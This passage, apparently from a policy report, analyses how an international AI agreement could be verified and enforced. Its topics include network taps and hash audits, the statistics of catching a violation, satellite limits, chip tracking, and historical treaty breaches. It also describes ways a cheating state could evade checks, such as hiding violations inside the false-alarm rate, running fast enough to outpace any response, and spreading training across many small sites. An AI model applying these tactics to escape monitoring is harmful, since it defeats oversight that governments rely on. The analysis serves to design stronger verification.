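Tamper-proof AI chips that blocked forbidden work would stop a violation even in a hidden building. But they would have to withstand a government that could study them for years in its own laboratories. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, individual researchers on low budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Such chips would also give whoever controlled the restrictions a way to shut down a rival's computers.

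A tamper-evident device only has to make secret interference impractical. MIRI suggests, for example, embedding electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles and recording the particles' pattern, so that inspectors can see whether it has changed.

Tamper-evident equipment is useful only if inspectors have the right to enter the data center and examine the equipment. Ideally, they would also have spare parts, so that they could replace a suspicious component and take it to a laboratory. As in the imaginary plutonium store, tampering just after one visit can go unnoticed until the next. Cankaya doubts that seals alone would stop a highly capable state, and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will also monitor the equipment continuously.

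### Recording the work and checking it later

Cankaya's proposed system would use existing AI chips and add separate devices around them. It would work as follows when a user sends a chatbot one question.

1. A device called a network tap copies the traffic on the cables connecting a group of AI chips to the outside world. The copy includes the question, the model's answer and everything else on the cable.
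2. The tap converts each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint. Anyone with the original data can recompute the hash, but nobody can work out the data from the hash. Changing the data at all would produce a different hash.
3. The tap sends the hashes to the inspectors through an optical fiber that splits the light, so the owner receives them too. The owner recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
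4. The owner stores the original data. The hashes commit it to that version of events without revealing it.
5. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The owner has to put the matching data into a small, isolated computing facility inside the data center, along with details such as which model and software it used.
6. Computers in the facility check the data against the hashes. They run the model on the same question again and compare the answer with the recorded one. Other software then judges whether the work was allowed.
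7. The owner, the inspectors and a third party each have their own computers in the facility, and a result leaves only if the computers agree. If nothing is wrong, the inspectors may learn only which hashes passed.

An owner who secretly trained a model would have to claim that the resulting traffic came from permitted work, and that explanation should prove false when the computers re-run the claimed work.

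The design duplicates equipment because neither side would trust a chip made by the other. Cankaya reports that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In this design, the only parts both sides must trust are simple ones without chips, such as the fiber splitters, which they can inspect.

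*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the purpose of taps at the edge of a data center as making it infeasible to get the results of a forbidden calculation out secretly. The taps don't stop the calculation from running, and they serve their purpose only if the owner has no other useful way to send data out. MIRI estimates that shielding, sensors and inspections could limit hidden leaks to a few kilobits per second for less than 1% of the cluster's cost. At five kilobits per second, sending out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. MIRI's estimate comes from a three-week review of published research, and nobody has tested the full set of defenses.

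Re-running a computation can also give a slightly different result, because computers round numbers as they go and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six obstacles to reproducing a trained model's answers exactly and offers a fix for each. Training is harder to verify. Inspectors could re-run the training between two saved copies of a partly trained model, but an owner might invent a plausible training history for a model it had trained some other way. Researchers have done only limited tests of the defenses against this.

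Cankaya would therefore start by verifying the use of trained models, and would rely on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. Verifying use could still provide early warning at a site that has promised not to train models, because training traffic would not match the permitted work. But if a site is allowed to train, an audit of the finished model may come too late.

### How many pieces to check, and how soon

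Suppose forbidden work makes up a share f of the record. The chance that a randomly chosen piece is innocent is 1 − f, and the chance that n such pieces are all innocent is (1 − f)^n. If re-running a forbidden piece always exposes it, the chance of catching the cheat is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the work is forbidden, inspectors who re-run 100 pieces have a 63% chance of detecting it, and re-running 300 raises the chance to 95%. If only 0.1% is forbidden, re-running 300 pieces gives a 26% chance, and inspectors need about 3,000 to reach 95%. As long as the record is large, these chances don't depend on the size of the data center.

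This makes even very slow methods practical. For example, a zero-knowledge proof lets an owner prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data. Producing one for a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 800 seconds on one chip. Cankaya calculates that at a data center with 200,000 chips, 100 chips working on proofs could check one in every 1.6 million of each day's requests. If every proof passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the work was forbidden, or about the work of 56 chips.

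The formula gives the chance that inspectors eventually find a violation. Whether they find it in time also depends on how long they wait before auditing the work. Suppose the owner of a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents secretly trains a model using 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft. Suppose also that inspectors re-run ten random pieces of each day's work, and that other governments need two weeks after a failed check to get the run stopped.

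| Share of chips on the secret run | Length of the run | Chance that a sampled piece is forbidden | Chance of stopping the run if inspectors audit the same day | Chance of stopping it if they audit ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 290 days | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| 1% | 29 days | 95% | 78% | 39% |
| 10% | 3 days | 96% | 0% | 0% |

The owner can't escape the sampling by using fewer chips. A smaller run leaves less evidence each day but takes longer, so the total chance of exposure hardly changes. Going faster doesn't hide the run either, but it leaves no time for a response, so a cheat who understood the system would use as many chips as it could.

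Checking more pieces helps only if there is time left to act. In the 29-day case, re-running 100 pieces a day instead of ten would raise the 39% chance to 99%. But if inspectors audited the work after 15 days instead of ten, they could not stop the run however many pieces they checked.

The audit delay includes the time to choose a piece, retrieve its data, re-run it and rule out an innocent error. Cankaya sees an advantage in auditing old records as well, because inspectors could return to them with better software and a cheat would have to guess what that software might find. These later audits are possible only if the owner keeps the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests storing sensitive user data for perhaps only days, which would protect users but force inspectors to choose their samples quickly.

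### What a failed check proves

Aumann and Lindell require their protocols to accuse only parties that have cheated. Checks on a data center can't guarantee this, because a memory error or a mistake in the inspectors' software might make a check fail even if no one has cheated.

Suppose inspectors re-run 10,000 pieces of work a day and one in 10,000 honest pieces fails, giving them about one false alarm a day. A secret run that made up 0.1% of the work would add ten failures a day and stand out. One that made up 0.01% would add only one, which inspectors might mistake for chance variation. More sampling would eventually reveal the higher failure rate, but inspectors would still have to work out which failures were violations.

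Errors in the chips themselves should be rare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites studies that found about one to thirty memory errors per billion hours of device operation. Most false alarms would probably come from misjudging what the work was for. Cankaya suggests that AI "inspector agents" could judge whether a model's answers show a forbidden use, but they would sometimes be wrong. A commenter on the draft warned that a cheater could keep its violations within the normal rate of false alarms and wait for inspectors to start ignoring the alarms.

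Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which errors are typical. The two sides would also agree on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that must end in a finding of either malfunction or cheating. The draft doesn't specify these investigations, and each would add to the detection time.

Inspectors might also need to convince other governments. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) points out that in the original covert model, the victim cannot prove the cheating to anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi had addressed this in 2012 with a version that produces evidence any third party can check. The shared hashes could provide similar evidence in a data center, because a third government could confirm that the owner's data didn't match them. An inspector agent's opinion that a model was designing weapons would be easier to dispute.

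### What is ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent approaches, which it calls layers. Any one of them, if complete, could in principle verify an agreement, and using several would make each harder to evade.

| Approach | How it could reveal cheating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Nobody has proved the features secure enough, and existing chips might need replacing |
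| Network taps | Separate devices record data moving between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Developers still need suitable taps, methods of analysis and computing clusters that both sides can secure |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Researchers cannot yet convert the readings into amounts of computing precisely enough |
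| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations in private meetings with inspectors | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Employees give inconsistent answers | Employees may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Third parties have difficulty checking the findings |

The assessment found that governments could introduce the three people-based approaches with relatively little preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project of that kind could involve many potential informants, though there may be fewer of them as AI systems take over more of the work. Cheaters will probably still be able to evade the three technical approaches until researchers make substantial progress. As of early 2025, researchers were doing little or no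 work on most of the specific problems.

*Verification for International AI Governance* forecasts that states could verify data center rules, assuming five years of serious effort. The limits would have to change a great deal in that time. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling sixfold each year, it would fall almost 8,000-fold over the five years.

The proposals from 2026 are meant to shorten the wait. Cankaya wants a system that governments could install in weeks or months, using parts that companies already make. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their recording device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. These are still designs, and Cankaya's draft leaves open how to install the taps securely and supply them with power. Developers would have to build a prototype and let skilled attackers try to defeat it before governments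 could rely on it.

### Access and secrets

Faster and more reliable detection usually requires deeper access, which exposes more secrets. Daley takes the argument about this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. Inspections may reveal weaknesses that the inspectors' government could exploit in a war.

The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden activities happen in the same building. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize from outside. A fermenter could be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors have to go inside, where they may see valuable industrial processes. Daley places AI data centers between these cases. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and the military.

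Even summary data can reveal a lot. Daley notes that a series of compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, while records of outages might show how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is. Inspectors would notice violations sooner with hourly reports than with monthly ones, but they would also learn much more about the laboratory. A government also has to consider what its rival might infer from stored data using future AI systems.

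Daley's answer is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that evidence of compliance is separate from everything else. The inspected party should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Nuclear researchers have built devices on this principle, such as CIVET, which analyzes radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passed the test. Hashes do something similar for AI. In routine monitoring, inspectors get fingerprints of the traffic, and its contents stay inside the data center.

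The isolated facility that re-runs the work is harder to protect, since some of its computers belong to the rival state and handle the owner's models and customer data. The covert-adversary argument doesn't help the owner here, because a single leak could reveal a valuable secret. Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could matter, but also that the facility could be as small as three server racks, which would make it practical to guard very closely.

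Daley says recent work has measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but calls it a conjecture that filtering could protect a frontier data center against a hostile state. A filter also cannot control what intelligence agencies infer by combining compliance data with other sources.

Filtering also works less well after a failed check, when inspectors need to see more to tell a malfunction from a violation and may have only days before the run ends. An honest owner might delay to protect its secrets, and a cheat could give the same excuse. Daley therefore wants the agreement to include a rapid challenge process. To be rapid, the process would have to specify in advance what the owner must show at each stage and by when.

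## How likely is a hidden AI project to be found?

A cheating state will favor the route with the lower risk of being caught, so even excellent monitoring of declared data centers will not deter it if covert projects are hard to find. Researchers have estimated how many chips a state could hide and how large a site must be for satellites to recognize it, but nobody has measured the chance of finding a covert project, so any figure for the yearly chance is a guess.

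### How many chips could a state hide?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on how large a hidden cluster could be.

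Investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house the chips in only 15% of cases, although it looked only for large sites and used public sources. The upper limit also assumes that the known owners are honest, but a government could secretly take chips from a company whose purchases are all on record.

Chip smuggling provides some evidence of how well governments can track chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000, and about half of those come from one case, in which prosecutors accuse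 employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

To estimate the total amount of diverted compute, Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of it is detected. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives a plausible range of 10% to 60% in some parts of the report and 10% to 80% in others. The 25% is the share that investigators ever detect, so it doesn't measure how soon they detect it. Catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments, but by then the chips may be running in a building that nobody has identified.

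A state hiding chips from treaty inspectors might avoid detection better than the smugglers have. Journalists found many of the sellers because the sellers wanted customers and selling these chips is legal within China, but a secret government project would not advertise. However, a treaty would oblige China to help trace the chips, which would give investigators access to records that American prosecutors can't get now.

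The AI Futures Project has estimated how much AI compute China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. If China started a year before the deal in the Plan A scenario and both sides were competent, the 80% range is 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000. The group thinks other governments would very likely, but not certainly, detect a project of that size.

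These percentages are small, but 1.4% of today's total of about 20 million chips would be about 280,000 chips. The longer governments wait to sign an agreement, the more compute the same share represents.

New chips should be easier to track than existing ones. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins this memory to the processors. Inspectors could compare the output of each stage and investigate any gap. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. If inspectors could track every new chip from every factory, including China's own, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement. The hidden stock would then shrink as chips wore out.

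### What satellites can see

A large data center is hard to hide from above because it must shed a lot of heat. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) but fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a building that small would be unusual. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how smaller clusters use more ordinary equipment.

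| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where similar equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW rests on a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to tell data centers from other buildings in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW.

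Four small sites are weak evidence, because a program that could recognize half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might begin to fail anywhere in that range. A perfect score above 10 MW would need a large sample to be convincing, since a program that misses one site in ten has a 4% chance of recognizing 30 out of 30. The sites were also ordinary data centers whose owners were not trying to hide them.

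The same 10 MW will also support more compute as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile of a data center in Nebraska, estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW and will have 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, a 10 MW site would have about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and 23,000 in 2028. If satellites could only recognize sites above a fixed power level, the gain in efficiency would therefore let projects with more and more compute go undetected.

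Deliberate concealment makes the search even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and consider a site of 100,000 difficult but not impossible to conceal. The AI Futures Project imagines a covert project under a hydroelectric dam, where it would have power and cooling water. Inspectors could look for unexplained electricity use, but they would need records from the suspected state's own utilities. Aircraft can take better pictures than satellites, but the state can refuse to let them into its airspace.

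The best time to notice a new site may be before it has any chips. Epoch AI uses free, frequently updated images from the Sentinel-2 satellites to see when builders clear land and put on roofs, then uses sharper images to count cooling units and estimate power. Inspectors who noticed a large site during construction could ask about it months before a training run began. A state could avoid early notice by converting an old factory, or by finishing the building before it signed the agreement.

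A project can also avoid attention by staying small. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI compute. Even after mapping a site perfectly, researchers may not know who is using it.

### People who might give it away

A hidden project needs staff, any of whom might report it. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the most effective at finding covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards and asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

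A hidden project is much more likely to be reported by its own staff if it employs many people. If each of 500 people independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 39%. With 50 people, it is 5%. A government can reduce these chances by choosing loyal staff and telling most of them very little.

AI may also reduce the number of people a project needs. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. Inspectors would then have few human experts to look for and would have to rely mainly on finding the chips.

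For now, the researchers who can advance frontier AI probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them, track when they change employers, and investigate if several experts in the same field disappeared from public view. Bank records might reveal unusual hiring or chip rentals. Police could also pose as recruiters for an illegal project to catch researchers willing to join one. These methods depend on access to people inside the suspected country, whose government may be running the project.

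Intelligence agencies can look for a hidden AI project without the suspected country's permission. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 let each side watch the other with its own satellites and sensors, and forbade interference with them. IFP recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation. But the agencies would have less to look for than in a search for nuclear weapons, because chips and data centers are the only parts of an AI project with much of a physical footprint. Outsiders can't estimate how likely the agencies are to succeed, because the agencies keep their methods secret.

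### Spreading the training over many small sites

A state could avoid building a large site by training one model across many small ones. Developers normally put all their chips in one place because the chips must exchange huge amounts of data. In a newer family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites compress and average their changes. The sites communicate so rarely that an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second can be enough.

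*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a state that trains for about two years while keeping every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored clusters. The table gives the cheapest setup for each amount of compute. The last column gives the compute an efficient, centralized run would need to produce an equally good model.

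| Training compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent centralized compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

A state could thus break the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP with two small rooms and less money than many houses cost. Larger runs are much less efficient. At 10^26 FLOP, the state would waste almost four-fifths of its computing.

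The larger figures are also speculative. The biggest published run using these methods, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so the last row extrapolates about 200-fold. Rahman also assumes the state has all the training data it needs. However, real-world methods may improve on the ones in the simulation.

A hidden project is more likely to be discovered if it is spread across more sites. Suppose inspectors have a 1% chance each year of finding any given site. Over two years, they would have a 4% chance of finding at least one of two sites, a 50% chance with 34 sites, and near certainty with 4,706. But finding one site might not be enough, because a cluster of 16 H100s would be legal on its own and inspectors would have to prove that it was part of a network. Rahman expects internet monitoring to help little, because the sites would exchange encrypted data at less than 40 megabits per second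 and could disguise the traffic pattern.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes making this strategy harder by also limiting each unregistered cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Older chips such as Nvidia's A100 are attractive for small sites because they have a lot of memory for their speed. MIRI estimates that this limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. It argues that a network of tens of thousands of sites would need so many technicians that somebody would reveal it.

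That is convincing for the largest runs, but a run of 10^24 FLOP hardly needs technicians. The memory limit wouldn't prevent such a run, since 16 H100s have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and Rahman's cheapest setups for both 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP use sites of that kind.

Tracking chips looks more promising, because a scattered project needs more of them than a centralized one. Inspectors could check a chip's location by having a server at a known place send it a coded question and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is no more than about 100 kilometers away. If thousands of registered chips stopped replying, inspectors would have a reason to investigate before any training run had finished. The system would not cover chips that a state had diverted before registration.

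### Checking limits on research

The MIRI draft bans some AI research as well as large training runs, and a secret research group can do useful work with very few chips. Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify or support such a ban. Eight of these, including search warrants, interviews, lie detection and the methods described above, concern covert projects. Most of the others apply to known laboratories and declared chips.

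At a known laboratory, an AI system could read all the code and report to inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research. The agreement could also require auditors to work there full-time, as inspectors have at US nuclear power plants since 1978. A cheaper method is to make several employees from different departments sign statements that no forbidden research is under way, but Scher thinks this would fail against a highly competent cheater.

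Some checks could expose a covert group indirectly. If the group developed a better training method on a few hidden chips, it might want to try the method on a large monitored cluster. Inspectors who reviewed the training code there could notice a technique that nobody had declared. They could also test publicly available models for improvements that the permitted research and compute did not explain. Neither check would detect a group that never released its models and never used a monitored cluster.

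Scher therefore considers secret data centers the hardest problem for a research ban too. A state could use one to run experiments and AI systems that do the research. Polygraphs might help if they were reliable. The CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2040 better lie detection will be one reason to be confident that nobody is running a covert project.

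### How weak signals add up

Suppose that in any one year, satellites, chip records, whistleblowers and intelligence services each have a 4% chance of exposing a particular hidden project. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96^4, or about 15%. Over five years, the chance rises to 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56%. These inputs are invented, but the calculation shows how several poor methods can together make a long project risky.

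The time inspectors have matters as much as their methods. If a violation brings its benefit after one year, a 15% annual chance of detection deters only a state that would gain less than about a fifth of what it would lose if caught. If the benefit takes five years, the same monitoring deters even a state that would gain about a quarter more than it would lose. Gan's example of an AI pause required a 32% chance of detection within 12 months. At 15% a year, inspectors would take about two years and five months to reach that. A cheating state can shorten the project, but as Rahman points out, finishing sooner takes more hardware and more sites, which are easier to notice.

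The calculation assumes that surviving one year doesn't change a project's chance of surviving the next. In practice, some projects will be much better hidden than others. A remote underground site with loyal staff and its own power supply might evade all four methods. The table compares two cases with the same 15% chance of discovery in the first year. In one, every project faces that risk every year. In the other, half the projects are careless and face a 30% yearly risk, while the rest are hidden too well ever to be found.

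| Years | Chance of discovery if every project faces 15% a year | Chance of discovery if half face 30% and half face none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 28% | 26% |
| 5 | 56% | 42% |
| 10 | 80% | 49% |

In the second case, waiting longer hardly helps after the first few years, because by then inspectors have found most of the careless projects. A government competent enough to run a frontier AI project may also be good at hiding it, as the Soviet Union was with its centrifuges.

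Signals can also reinforce each other. A worried employee might name a town, which would tell satellite analysts where to look and investigators whose purchases to check. Inspectors who pool their information could therefore have a better chance of finding a hidden project than the simple calculation implies, at least if the project leaves some trace. They would have to share the information promptly, and intelligence agencies may resist sharing if it would reveal their sources.

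### False alarms

Bitcoin mines could cause disputes over inspections, as ambiguous seismic signals did in the 1963 test-ban talks. The mines use a lot of electricity day and night and give off heat, as AI data centers do. A thermal satellite image taken by SatVu (2025), which sells such images, shows active cooling systems and substations at a data center in Texas, but that data center mines bitcoin. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, some of which can draw up to 500 MW.

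Inspectors could probably check every large suspect site. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Under an agreement, owners would have declared most of those with AI chips, and inspectors could visit the rest, along with the bitcoin mines. But the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power.

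Suppose a country has a million buildings that could house a small cluster, and ten of them do. A program that recognizes 90% of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings would flag nine clusters and about 10,000 other buildings. If inspectors then checked the electricity records of the flagged buildings, with the same error rates, about eight clusters and 100 other buildings would remain. A third such check would leave about seven clusters and one other building. The checks narrow the list this much only if they make different mistakes, and all three might wrongly flag a bitcoin mine.

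The more evidence inspectors require before accusing a site, the less often they will accuse an innocent one. Suppose there is one hidden project with a 15% chance of attracting suspicion each year, and inspectors also suspect ten innocent sites a year. Only about one suspicion in 68 would be correct. If governments treated every suspicion as proof of cheating, they would soon destroy the agreement. But after dozens of false alarms, they might ignore the real one. A cheat could make this more likely by building harmless sites that look suspicious.

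Inspectors could wait for a second kind of evidence before making an accusation, but that would take longer. With the four methods above, there is a 56% chance that at least one finds the project within five years, but only a 16% chance that at least two do so independently. The real figure for two should be higher, because inspectors would know where to look after the first clue. The quickest way to settle the matter is to go inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

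## What happens after a violation is found

The deterrence condition assumes that when a violation such as a hidden data center is found in time, other governments respond and leave the cheat with the punishment payoff (P). If they argue about the evidence until the project is finished, or decide to overlook the violation, the cheat gets the temptation payoff (T), just as if nobody had noticed.

### Iklé's question

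In January 1961, when the great powers were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. He thought the debate concentrated on how to detect violations and neglected what would follow. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his central claim that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

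A government planning to cheat can therefore hope to avoid consequences even if it is caught. Its victim might prefer not to acknowledge the breach, because doing so would create pressure to act. The victim might accuse the government but fail to convince its allies. Or everyone might agree that a breach occurred and still do nothing.

Better sensors might add little to deterrence if an effective response to a violation is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a violation in time. If they do, there is a 70% chance that the victim makes a public accusation, then a 70% chance that its allies accept it, then a 60% chance that they act effectively. The cheater faces only a 26% chance of an effective response. Perfect detection would raise this to 29%, whereas raising the chance of effective action from 60% to 90% would raise it to 40%.

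Iklé expected victims to hesitate to respond because they often have long-term policies that matter more than punishing one breach. He thought world opinion would help little, since people forget quickly. Sanctions would impress cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and he doubted that they would work without military backing.

Iklé's RAND paper *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) distinguishes military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further. Restoration is a weak deterrent because a cheat gains if nobody finds out, and otherwise ends up no worse off than if there had never been an agreement. Iklé called this bet "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response, such as a lasting military build-up, deters better, but the victim must pay for it and accept a more dangerous competition.

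In Gan's model of an AI pause, the only response to a violation is restoration, meaning a return to the race. Iklé's objection therefore applies in full to a government that likes racing nearly as much as pausing.

### The American standard

American officials have included time to respond in their definition of effective verification. At Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the arms negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and "thereby deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, notes that Secretary of State James Baker repeated this definition in 1992 and added that verification should also reveal patterns of small violations, even if they posed no immediate risk.

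Verification can miss some violations and still meet Nitze's standard. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23 missiles, a type that the INF Treaty banned, which is how the United States learned that the Soviet Union had given them to three of its allies. The allies had 72 in all, and the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 other missiles under the treaty, so the US government still concluded that the treaty had made the West safer. An AI agreement has less room for such oversights, because a state can make any number of copies of one hidden model.

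The standard also assumes that governments can agree on what they have detected. In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, Woolf (2011) describes how analysts turn raw data into a picture of the other side's activities and political leaders then judge whether those activities violate the treaty. Woolf calls this judgment "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", since the treaty's wording may be unclear and the data almost always leave some doubt.

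A state can exploit that doubt by denying the violation. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) reports that meetings about the accusation made little progress because Russia continued to deny it. According to press reports, Russia was deploying the missile by February 2017. The United States left the treaty in 2019, which freed it to build similar missiles but did not remove Russia's.

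### North Korea and Syria

North Korea admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Within months, the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. When the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported the case to the UN Security Council in April 1993. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

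In 1994 North Korea unloaded reactor fuel that contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The United States pressed for sanctions and considered bombing the site, but feared a war that would devastate South Korea. It negotiated instead, and North Korea froze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said sanctions played an important part in North Korea's decision, according to Roberts.

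The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor, withdrew from the treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test.

Inspectors had therefore found the first violation about 14 years before the test. That is early enough by almost any standard, but the response only delayed the bomb. The response to the second violation, which involved uranium, may even have hastened the bomb, because ending the deal also ended the freeze on plutonium.

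The response to Syria's secret reactor was faster. In the spring of 2007, Israel obtained photographs from inside a building in the Syrian desert where Syria was completing a nuclear reactor that the IAEA had not found. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, so President George W. Bush declined to bomb it. Israel bombed it on September 6, about six months after getting the photographs. It wanted to strike before the reactor started, since bombing it later could have spread radioactive material.

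The official process took years. Syria cleared away the ruins and put up another building. IAEA inspectors visited in 2008 and found uranium particles, but the agency did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. Its board then referred Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

Israel met Nitze's standard in Syria by detecting a significant violation in time and denying Syria the benefit. But Israel acted on its own intelligence without waiting for anyone to agree, and Syria was too weak to risk a war over the attack. Neither the United States nor China could count on the other to avoid war if attacked.

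A working paper from Deep Cuts, a commission of German, Russian and American arms control experts, calls the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes", citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) draw a stronger conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War but lacked the will to enforce it. They expect China to treat an AI agreement as Germany treated Versailles, and want the United States to restrict China's access to chips without an agreement. The North Korean case is some evidence against such a general conclusion, since even a hesitant response to a known violation led to a freeze that lasted eight years.

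### From evidence to action

A response to an AI violation would involve four steps, each of which takes time.

| Step | What governments have to do | What could slow them down |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Rule out innocent explanations and show what happened | Agencies want to protect their sources, and the suspect delays access |
| Attribution | Establish who ordered the work | One company may own the chips while another rents them from abroad |
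| Decision | Agree that the violation is serious and choose a response | Allies want their own proof and may have little at stake |
| Action | Carry out the response | The law, technical obstacles and fear of war |

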